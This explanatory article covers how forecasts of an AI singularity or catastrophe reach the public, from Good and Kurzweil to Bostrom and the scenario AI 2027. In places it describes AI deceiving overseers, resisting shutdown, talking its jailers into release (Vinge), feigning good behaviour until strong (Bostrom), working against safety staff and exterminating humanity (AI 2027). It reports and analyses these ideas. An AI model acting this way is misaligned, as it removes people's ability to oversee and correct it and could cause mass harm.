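# How forecasts of an AI singularity or catastrophe are presented to the public, and how audiences and media respond

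## What are singularity and AI catastrophe forecasts?

Singularity and AI catastrophe forecasts are public claims about what will happen to human society once machines can out-think people. A singularity forecast is a prediction of a change so deep that nobody can describe what comes after it. A catastrophe forecast is a claim that AI may kill everyone or permanently deprive people of power over their own affairs, even if it gives no date or probability. Since the 1990s, novelists, scientists, engineers and campaigners have made such claims to general audiences in essays, popular books, open letters and, more recently, social media posts.

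### The basic terms

The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, set out the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Technology would first produce something smarter than a person, which would then drive further progress at an increasing pace, partly by creating still smarter successors. Vinge thought this could also happen through computer networks, people closely joined to machines or biologically improved brains, but most later forecasts tie it to AI alone.

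Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has a lower threshold. It covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A forecast of "superintelligence within five years" is therefore much bolder under the institute's definition than under the bill's.

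In the loose sense, recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. AI already does much of the work of making AI. The company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. Anthropic uses the term in a stricter sense, for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human in the process. It wrote that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable.

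A timeline is the date or range of dates by which a forecaster expects a given level of AI. Vinge, for example, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar dates because, he noted, AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past three decades.

p(doom), finally, borrows the mathematician's notation for a probability. It is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers that researchers attribute to AI, lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as the usual contents of "doom", and adds that no standard method exists for arriving at the figure. The answers run the whole length of the scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives 0% for the computer scientist Yann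 LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and nearly 100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Taking one forecast apart

An invented forecast might read, "If nothing is done, there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." It has an event (everyone dies), a date (within ten years), a probability (10%) and a condition (nothing is done), but no mechanism, which would explain how AI kills everyone. Most forecasts that reach the public lack at least one of these five parts, and listeners supply the missing parts themselves.

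The event matters because "doom" covers very different outcomes, so two people who exchange bare p(doom) figures cannot tell whether they disagree. *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on a forum for people who study AI risk, argues that extinction and disempowerment probably call for different preventive measures and should not share one number. Precise events also make forecasts comparable. Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of fixed sizes. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Extinction would include those deaths, so anyone who accepts this figure must also put the overall chance of extinction by 2050 below 5%. Such a person can still hold the invented forecast, but only if they think its condition ("if nothing is done") is less likely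 than not to come true.

The date turns a probability into a rate. Suppose the risk is the same every year and call it r. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through ten is (1 − r) multiplied by itself ten times. If that product must equal 90%, r comes to about 1.05%. So a 10% chance within ten years is about 1% a year. Stretch or shrink the period and the same "10%" becomes a different claim:

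| Claim, made in late 2026 | Years covered | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by the end of 2030 | about 4 | about 2.6% |
| 10% within ten years | 10 | about 1% |
| 10% by 2100 | about 74 | about 0.14% |
| 10% at some time | no limit | undefined |

Conversely, a steady risk of 1.05% a year adds up to 65% over a century. Few forecasters believe the risk is steady, since they expect the danger to cluster around the arrival of superintelligence, but the calculation shows how much a forecast depends on its deadline. Deadlines are also easy to misreport. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the sentence correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, which more than doubles the yearly risk. *Stop talking about p(doom)*,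 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some people use the term without any deadline.

An insurer can arrive at a 10% probability by counting past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the event has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases, and that there is no tested theory to use instead. Unlike a 10% chance of rain, a 10% chance of extinction by AI is therefore a degree of belief, even when it is sincere and carefully considered. The speaker would be about as surprised by the event as by drawing one particular ball out of ten.

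Forecasts of AI catastrophe describe two broad kinds of mechanism. In one, people use AI to make a biological weapon or cripple vital infrastructure. In the other, the AI escapes human control, deceives its overseers and resists shutdown. In *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, the Spanish technology site Xataka breaks the loss-of-control story into four steps: someone builds AI far superior to humans, that AI speeds up the development of its successors, the acceleration is rapid, and the resulting systems gain enough autonomy that nobody can stop them. If each step had a 56% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have about a 10% chance of happening. Laying out the steps lets a sceptic dispute each one, which a single overall probability does not.

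A forecast may also depend on a condition. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they impose strict limits, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 6%, the average of the two. A reporter who drops "if nothing is done" and prints "10%" overstates her estimate by two-thirds and leaves out what people could do to lower the risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post similarly complains that a p(doom) without conditions sounds like a constant of nature and encourages fatalism. Retellings can also add conditions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the researcher's sentence in full, and it contains no condition, but Leanne Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards".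 Forecasts often have a second condition, that someone builds superintelligence. A person who sees a 20% chance of disaster if it is built, and a 50% chance that it is built in time, may honestly give either 20% or 10% as her p(doom).

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they stand to gain or lose

Futurist authors make a living by being interesting about the future. A striking date sells books, and a missed one does the author surprisingly little harm if they choose which predictions to remember. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who prospered by advertising his successes. Vinge took a bigger risk than he needed to by giving a latest year for his forecast.

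Scientists bring credibility from their other work to these forecasts and can damage it. Some also leave their fields. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes how Jacob Tsimerman announced, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. But the views of famous scientists who take up the cause do not represent those of their field. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, and the answers did not match the headlines about extinction.

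People who work at AI companies know the technology best but also have the most conflicted interests. Their warnings can frighten regulators and customers, but can also advertise how powerful their products are. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reports that many people saw the September 2026 warning as either a blunder or "fear marketing" weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market flotation. However, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to protest against the race to superintelligence and, according to Xataka, gave up his financial stake in the company. As Xataka notes, this is evidence that he believes what he says, but not that he is correct. Chief executives' beliefs are harder to judge, since several have given risk estimates of about 10 to 25% and continued building the technology.

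Campaigners want laws, donations and recruits, so a high number is useful to them now. One participant in the forum discussion noted the oddity that people who argue that the world underrates the danger ask for resources today but do not expect to be around if they turn out to be right. Journalists gain readers from an alarming figure, and critics of the alarm gain readers too. These interests are a reason to check a forecast's parts, but they do not show whether it is true.

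### Four kinds of response

Taking AI risk "seriously" can mean any of four things. One is awareness, which means that the idea has reached someone. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has measured a stricter version called unprompted awareness, the share of people who name AI in answer to an open question. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and counts those who write "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware, but not those who write "technology". Unprompted awareness is lower than simple familiarity, because a person may know the argument well and still list nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change instead. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, put a similar question to 1,452 adults in Britain.

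Stated concern is what people report when a pollster raises the subject. Respondents can easily agree that extinction by AI would be worrying, even if they had not thought about it before being asked. Salience is how important people rank the issue relative to all others. It can be low while concern is high. In a poll by the American magazine The Argument, a quarter of voters thought that AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue.

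Action is what people do, such as voting on the issue, giving money, changing jobs, or no longer using a product. Belief doesn't always lead to action, and reluctance to act can keep even well-informed people from forming a view. Gowers admits that he long avoided reading about extinction risk because he feared that if he believed in it, he would have to do something. He wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he thought there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and was making no great effort to reduce it. Other people hear a forecast and give it little or no weight, which is called discounting. A poll that measures only awareness doesn't distinguish them from people who are convinced.

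### Framing, and how researchers test it

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out more than others. "A 10% chance that everyone dies" and "a 90% chance that we come through" express the same estimate. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster. Framing also affects surveys of experts. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future, explains in its *FAQ* that it randomly gives respondents one of two versions of a question. One version lists years and asks how likely a given advance is by each, and the other lists probabilities and asks for the year when the advance will reach each one.

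This use of chance defines a survey experiment. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and a computer randomly assigns half to read a catastrophe forecast and half to read about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were alike on average in age, politics, temperament and prior knowledge of AI before they read anything. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other say they are concerned, the text is the likely cause, since chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about four percentage points between groups of that size.

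A before-and-after survey lacks a comparison group. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, polled the audience before and after a talk that Soares gave at Harvard. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. But these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median before it was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023, though the Harvard question also asked people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" and the researchers' question did not. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched sample. Those who remained answered the same question twice in one evening with the speaker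 in the room, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have pushed the second answers up. The talk may well have changed minds, but the survey cannot separate the effect of its arguments from the effects of social pressure, repetition, or spending an hour thinking about extinction.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, but researchers must also recruit carefully if the groups are to resemble the country's population. The gap between the groups usually reflects answers given minutes after reading, so researchers must question both groups again weeks later to learn whether a change lasts. To learn whether it affects behaviour, they must offer both groups something to do, such as signing a petition or giving away part of their payment, and count who does it.

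## How did the singularity reach general readers before 2022?

The British statistician I. J. Good first published the argument behind most singularity forecasts in 1965, in *Advances in Computers*, an annual for specialists. Over the next half-century, roboticists, novelists, inventors and philosophers brought it to much larger audiences. Some presented it as the best news in history and others as a warning of extinction, but their reasoning was much the same.

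Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Since these include designing machines, it could design better ones, starting what is now called recursive self-improvement. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human beings far behind. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to have a child. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that spending twice as much might produce an ultraintelligent one. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended.

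Good opened by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat notes that people who quote Good usually leave out both remarks. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes the first but cuts the last-invention sentence off before the proviso. In a short biography he wrote for an award in 1998, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it from Good's former assistant.

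### Moravec's robot children and Vinge's two futures

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote for popular science readers. His *Mind Children* (1988) presents intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. He expected machines as complex as people within the next century, and after that a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec*). He insisted that this was "not oblivion".

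Moravec also offered his readers a way to escape death, which gave them a personal reason to agree with him. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a review in The New Yorker, quoted at length his procedure for moving a mind into a computer. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and builds a computer model of one thin layer of brain tissue. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the model. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. Moravec also imagined a simulator detailed enough to bring back people who had already died.

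Reviewers enjoyed Moravec's book without quite believing it. Kirkus Reviews (1988) found "a lot of sci-fi fun and games" in it but respected his knowledge, and assured readers that the robots would not take over, even though the book is about machines displacing humans. Leithauser called it a tonic but thought Moravec too cheerful about the psychological harm, and suspected that by making itself immortal humanity would make itself extinct. Foreign publishers pitched the book in opposite ways. The French edition was titled *Une Vie Après la Vie* ("a life after life"), while the German subtitle described a race between human and artificial intelligence.

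Vinge's 1993 essay, which predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, reached a wider public when *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine with roots in the counterculture, printed a slightly changed version. Vinge warned in the abstract that "the human era will be ended" shortly after superhuman intelligence becomes possible. He thought that I. J. Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect governments to prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only lets someone else get there first.

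He also doubted that people could keep the machine locked up. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you do, he argued, then over years of your own time you could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

Vinge then described a bad future and a good one. In the bad one, humanity dies out, or minds much like ours survive as components inside larger machines, which he thought might be worse. In the good one, people become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows. But he came to doubt that the two were so different, since a mind that kept growing would eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Despite his "rampant technological optimism", he wrote, he would sometimes have preferred to look at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He also wrote that if hardware stopped improving in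 the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, that would be a sign that the runaway would never start.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, gave the singularity its largest audience and its most cheerful tone. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave dates for his predictions. According to Tech Monitor, he calculated that computers would overtake the human brain in computing power around 2020. *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* (Talbott, 1999) summarises the book as predicting that by 2029, $1,000 would buy the capacity of a thousand human brains, and most people would believe computers that claimed to be conscious. In *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil told The Christian Science Monitor that scanning a person's brain and recreating its processes in a computer would be possible by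 2029 and routine by 2040. The interviewer noticed that his calm, assured manner made the idea sound less threatening.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045, and the Los Angeles Times used that date in its headline, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. The book rests on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes a passage in which he expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress instead of 100.

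That number comes from assuming that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first decade of the century brings 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, the second brings 40, the third 80, and the tenth 10,240. The total is 20,460 years, half of it from the 2090s. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead, the same method would give only 1,240 years. Readers had to accept both a precise rate and its persistence for a century, although the law sounds like an observation about the past.

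Kurzweil promised that machines and people would merge, medicine would reverse ageing, and technology would end hunger, poverty and pollution. He did not deny the risks, but in the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* he mentioned them only in passing, writing that new ideas would conquer age-old problems "and introduce a few new problems along the way".

Moravec's *Robot*, which had just appeared in 1999, predicted that machines would match human intelligence in under fifty years. In his Los Angeles Times column *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999), Gary Chapman reported that more than 300 people had packed an auditorium at Indiana University for a symposium subtitled "The End of Humanity?". Its organiser, Rob Kling, asked where superintelligent machines would come from, given that industry wanted machines for narrow tasks and showed little demand for general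 intelligence. This was a fair description of the market in 1999, though companies now compete to sell general-purpose AI.

Other critics attacked the underlying theory of mind. In The New York Times, the philosopher Colin McGinn relied on John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person follows rote rules to hold an intelligent conversation without understanding a word. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position. Moravec replied in a letter to The New York Times Book Review (1999) that a human being would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work to produce one second of such conversation, and that computer scientists found the argument absurd. The length of time suggests that intuitions about a person with a rulebook may be a poor guide to a system of that size, though it does not show that the person or the computer understands anything.

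Some readers did not react as either author would have hoped. The reviewer for *Fantasy & Science Fiction* expected the two books to be invigorating but came away unsettled, as when calculating how few books anyone has time to read before dying. Stalder (2000), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)*, found Kurzweil's book "in equal measures interesting and annoying" and was saddened that it had taken this to get Germany's arts pages to cover the cultural side of technology.

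By 2005 the reception was warmer in some places and more sarcastic in others. Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* quotes Publishers Weekly, which was struck by how far Kurzweil's vision seemed "downright plausible". In a jacket blurb, Bill Gates called Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. The Los Angeles Times reviewer wrote drily that Kurzweil had "stumbled on a discovery of earth-shattering importance".

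### Joy reads the same books as a warning

In the spring of 2000, *Wired* magazine printed a long article by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had helped create the Unix and Java software that much of the internet ran on. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and reading an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which frightened him. Joy thought computers would probably be a million times more powerful by 2030, enough for an intelligent robot, which could soon make copies of itself. He accepted Kurzweil's timetable but felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

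The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most described people who come to depend on machines so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide. Readers learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy began handing the passage to friends and watching how they reacted when they learned who wrote it. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

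Joy added genetic engineering and nanotechnology to robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single self-copying machine or microbe can become many. Because these technologies need knowledge more than rare materials or large factories, a small group could cause the kind of destruction that once required a state. Joy therefore asked scientists to give up certain lines of research, which he called relinquishment. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

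Joy cited two estimates to show how serious the danger was. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a nearly 50% chance that it would not. Kurzweil was a famous optimist, but he had conceded a risk that Joy found appalling, so the two disagreed largely about how to respond to it.

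The article reads like a confession. Joy wrote about his grandmother, the science fiction of his teens and his doubts about his own career, and finished at almost six in the morning. He complained that colleagues who knew the dangers were "strangely silent" or told him they were nothing new. His friend Danny Hillis, who had built supercomputers, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

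Bill Joy's article in *Wired* drew press attention partly because of who wrote it and where it appeared. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, called it a "controversial cover story" and asked whether the future would look like Star Trek or Terminator. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, found it significant that *Wired* had turned to warning about digital technology after promoting it for most of a decade. Brown was the chief scientist of Xerox and Duguid a researcher at Berkeley, so neither was hostile to technology.

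Brown and Duguid's main criticism was that Joy, like Kurzweil, had left society out. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Both groups ignored the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties that then greatly slowed the technology. Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They also argued that a good warning can prevent the thing it predicts, as they believed Malthus's forecast of mass starvation had done, so Joy's warning could be useful even if it proved wrong. Their claims about the machines themselves have held up less well. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, but computers now converse fluently.

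### 2014: a philosopher, a physicist and an entrepreneur

In the following years some of those who had embraced the singularity began to treat it mainly as a danger. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Singularity Institute started from Good's intelligence explosion and described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it. In 2013 the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The founders of a proposed Cambridge centre on "extinction-level" risks also traced their subject to Good. CSER's account of the project, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, wrongly states that Good's paper appeared in *New Scientist*, which would have given it far more readers than it had.

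The standard book on this version is *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. It was published by a university press and is hard for general readers, but it became a New York Times bestseller. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that nearly every goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might turn the whole planet into them. It might also behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win.

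Bostrom reported surveys in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040, but he gave no date of his own. He warned that much of his book was probably wrong, and he mostly avoided the word "singularity" because of its utopian and millenarian associations. He too wrote that handling the transition safely could lead to a flourishing civilisation spread across the galaxies.

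Famous supporters gave the public much shorter warnings. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". In November he wrote on the website Edge that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most, though the comment soon disappeared.

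Stephen Hawking, one of the world's best-known scientists, had co-signed an article in The Independent that May, timed to the film *Transcendence*. It called the creation of AI potentially the biggest event in human history and possibly the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. In December he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He gave no date or probability in that interview, and spent only a sentence or two on how it might happen.

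Many AI researchers were irritated. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. But Gates, whose praise had helped to sell Kurzweil's book, said in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned. The same month, the blogger Tim Urban explained both sides to a large online readership, sorting the thinkers into a "Confident Corner" that included Kurzweil and an "Anxious Avenue" that included Bostrom.

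### A secular apocalypse?

People mocked the singularity as a religion before scholars studied it as one. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), it is "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the evangelical belief that Christ will lift the faithful into heaven and leave everyone else behind. The phrase caught on, usually as "the rapture of the nerds", and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a comic novel in 2012. The science writer John Horgan cited MacLeod's joke in 2008 when he dismissed the singularity as a religious vision with no scientific basis.

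Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, compared the popular books of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in a 2008 article and then in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that in both, the writer feels alienated from a corrupt world, expects a perfect one to replace it soon, and promises believers new and purified bodies there. In the modern version, the corruption is biological decay and the new body is digital. Geraci also argued that these stories brought roboticists prestige and helped them win public support and funding.

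Much in the texts supports him. Moravec called people "uncomfortable halfbreeds", looked forward to thought "freed from bondage to a mortal body", and planned a resurrection. Good wrote that man would probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image". Vinge ended his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond our comprehension.

Jedlička (2026), drawing on Geraci and the anthropologist Beth Singler, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people already see AI as something that will either save the world or end it. He thinks this belief can rally supporters and opponents long before any such machine exists. It can even keep the prediction from coming true, if enough people act to stop what they expect.

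The comparison to apocalypse suits Moravec and Kurzweil better than Joy and Bostrom. An apocalypse in Geraci's sense ends in a new world that is certain to arrive, which is close to what Moravec and Kurzweil describe. Joy and Bostrom say people can avoid disaster by changing course, which makes them more like Jonah, who told Nineveh it would fall in forty days and saw the city repent and survive.

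A forecast can resemble a religious story and still be accurate. People had imagined the world ending in fire for millennia before physicists built bombs that could burn cities. Geraci's account may explain why the singularity appeals to people and why they describe it as they do, but whether machines can outthink people, and what they would do next, depends on facts about computers and brains.

In 1989, Leithauser wished that Moravec had said more about religion, but admitted that theological debate was "hardly germane" to the argument, which depended on whether a machine can duplicate a human mind. If it cannot, he thought, most of Moravec's projections are pipe dreams, but if it can, the traditional religions will have to change. *Essay Review* (Hutchinson, 2000), a review of Kurzweil for a Christian journal, had a similar priority. It opened by complaining that futurologists start from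 plausible but unverified principles and follow them for as long as the reader's patience lasts.

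## How do writers make a forecast of rupture readable?

Vinge held that nobody's models work past the singularity. If so, a writer describing it to the public must either stop just as the account becomes interesting or guess what happens next. Writers in the 2020s found several ways around this problem. Each makes a forecast easier to read, remember or pass on, but leaves out something a careful forecaster would have kept.

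### The dated story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. It starts in mid-2025, with AI agents that can order a burrito but bungle simple jobs. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AIs to speed up its own research, and each model helps to build the next. China steals one of them in February 2027. In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to The New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Readers then choose between two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by the end of 2030 humanity is extinct. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its AI on a safer design, and people stay in control.

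Readers spend longest in the year when events move fastest. Five headings cover the eighteen months to the end of 2026, twelve cover 2027 alone, and 2028, 2029 and 2030 get one each. Readers can therefore track, month by month, a process that the company's own staff "can barely follow". Small details convey the speed, as when researchers go to bed and wake to another week's worth of progress, or suggest an idea and hear from an AI that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

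The AI Futures Project describes human extinction in only a few lines. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons, lets them spread silently, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors, listed as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines". Nobody pleads or fights back, and the passage reads like an encyclopaedia entry about a past event.

AI 2027 states its doubts openly, but puts most of them in boxes beside the story. According to one box, the forecast is much less certain after 2026, and the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. The story itself is told in the present tense, without hedging.

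Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained why it was written as a scenario in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that a concrete scenario gives others something definite to disagree with. He added that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that readers are more likely to finish it. According to the project's website, specific predictions also let people check years later who was right. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that too few people were thinking about superintelligence and that very few of them used "the medium of actual concrete stories".

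The story's writers tried for a while to write a happy ending that would hold up even if a delay of two or three months were too short to make the AI safe, but they could not produce one that seemed realistic. They thought the extinction ending was the more likely of the two, but worried that publishing it alone would make them look more certain than they were.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. He also wanted people to enjoy reading the forecast. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the team's website credits him with "the fun parts".

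### The year in the title

A story needs specific dates, but a forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. When the group began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, meaning that he thought the crucial advances were as likely to come by then as later. By publication his median had moved to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the story kept its date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". The team could quickly change a number in a spreadsheet, but moving the story's date meant rewriting the plot, which Lifland agreed would have been a lot of work.

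The most likely year in a forecast can be far from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 8%, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after that. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will come later, and her median is 2030.

The figures published with the story are lopsided in this way. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in March 2027, nine months before superintelligence.

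| Forecaster, April 2025 | Median year for a superhuman coder | Range holding 80% of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland (an author of the story) | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three professional forecasters, combined | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Lifland's median was three years later than the story's date, and he gave at least a one-in-ten chance that the milestone would come after 2050. His estimates assumed no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption to supplies. Even so, 2027 was among the most likely years in all the forecasters' models, so the title was defensible as a mode. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", in which events move faster than in about four out of five of the outcomes the authors considered possible.

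Readers will remember 2027 more easily than the qualification that it was only the most likely year. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical paper, condenses the core thesis to "Superhuman AI likely by 2027", which turns the most likely year into a probable deadline. Lifland told AXRP that the name *AI 2027* had fixed attention on the date more than the team anticipated. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining how their most likely year differed from their medians. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had mistaken a most likely year for a confident prediction, then compared it with later medians as though the two measured the same thing. The team's estimates have also changed since publication, but much of the gap between 2027 and the later medians existed from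 the start.

### Does a detailed story seem likelier than it is?

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, but people often judge that it does. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the break a cause, and an event with a cause is easier to picture.

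*AI 2027* gives causes for its events throughout. The Chinese theft explains the race, the race explains the committee's vote, and the vote explains the takeover. A reader who finds each step natural may never multiply the steps together. Lifland puts the chance that an AI would have the particular goals the story gives it at perhaps 10% or 20%. At 15%, adding just three more details with an even chance each brings the probability of the whole story below 2%. This is the serious version of the complaint that *AI 2027* is only science fiction. The story's caveats have to counter a well-documented tendency to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail. Tversky and Kahneman showed this tendency with one-sentence scenarios, so their result cannot show how far people misjudge a long story with footnotes and boxes of caveats.

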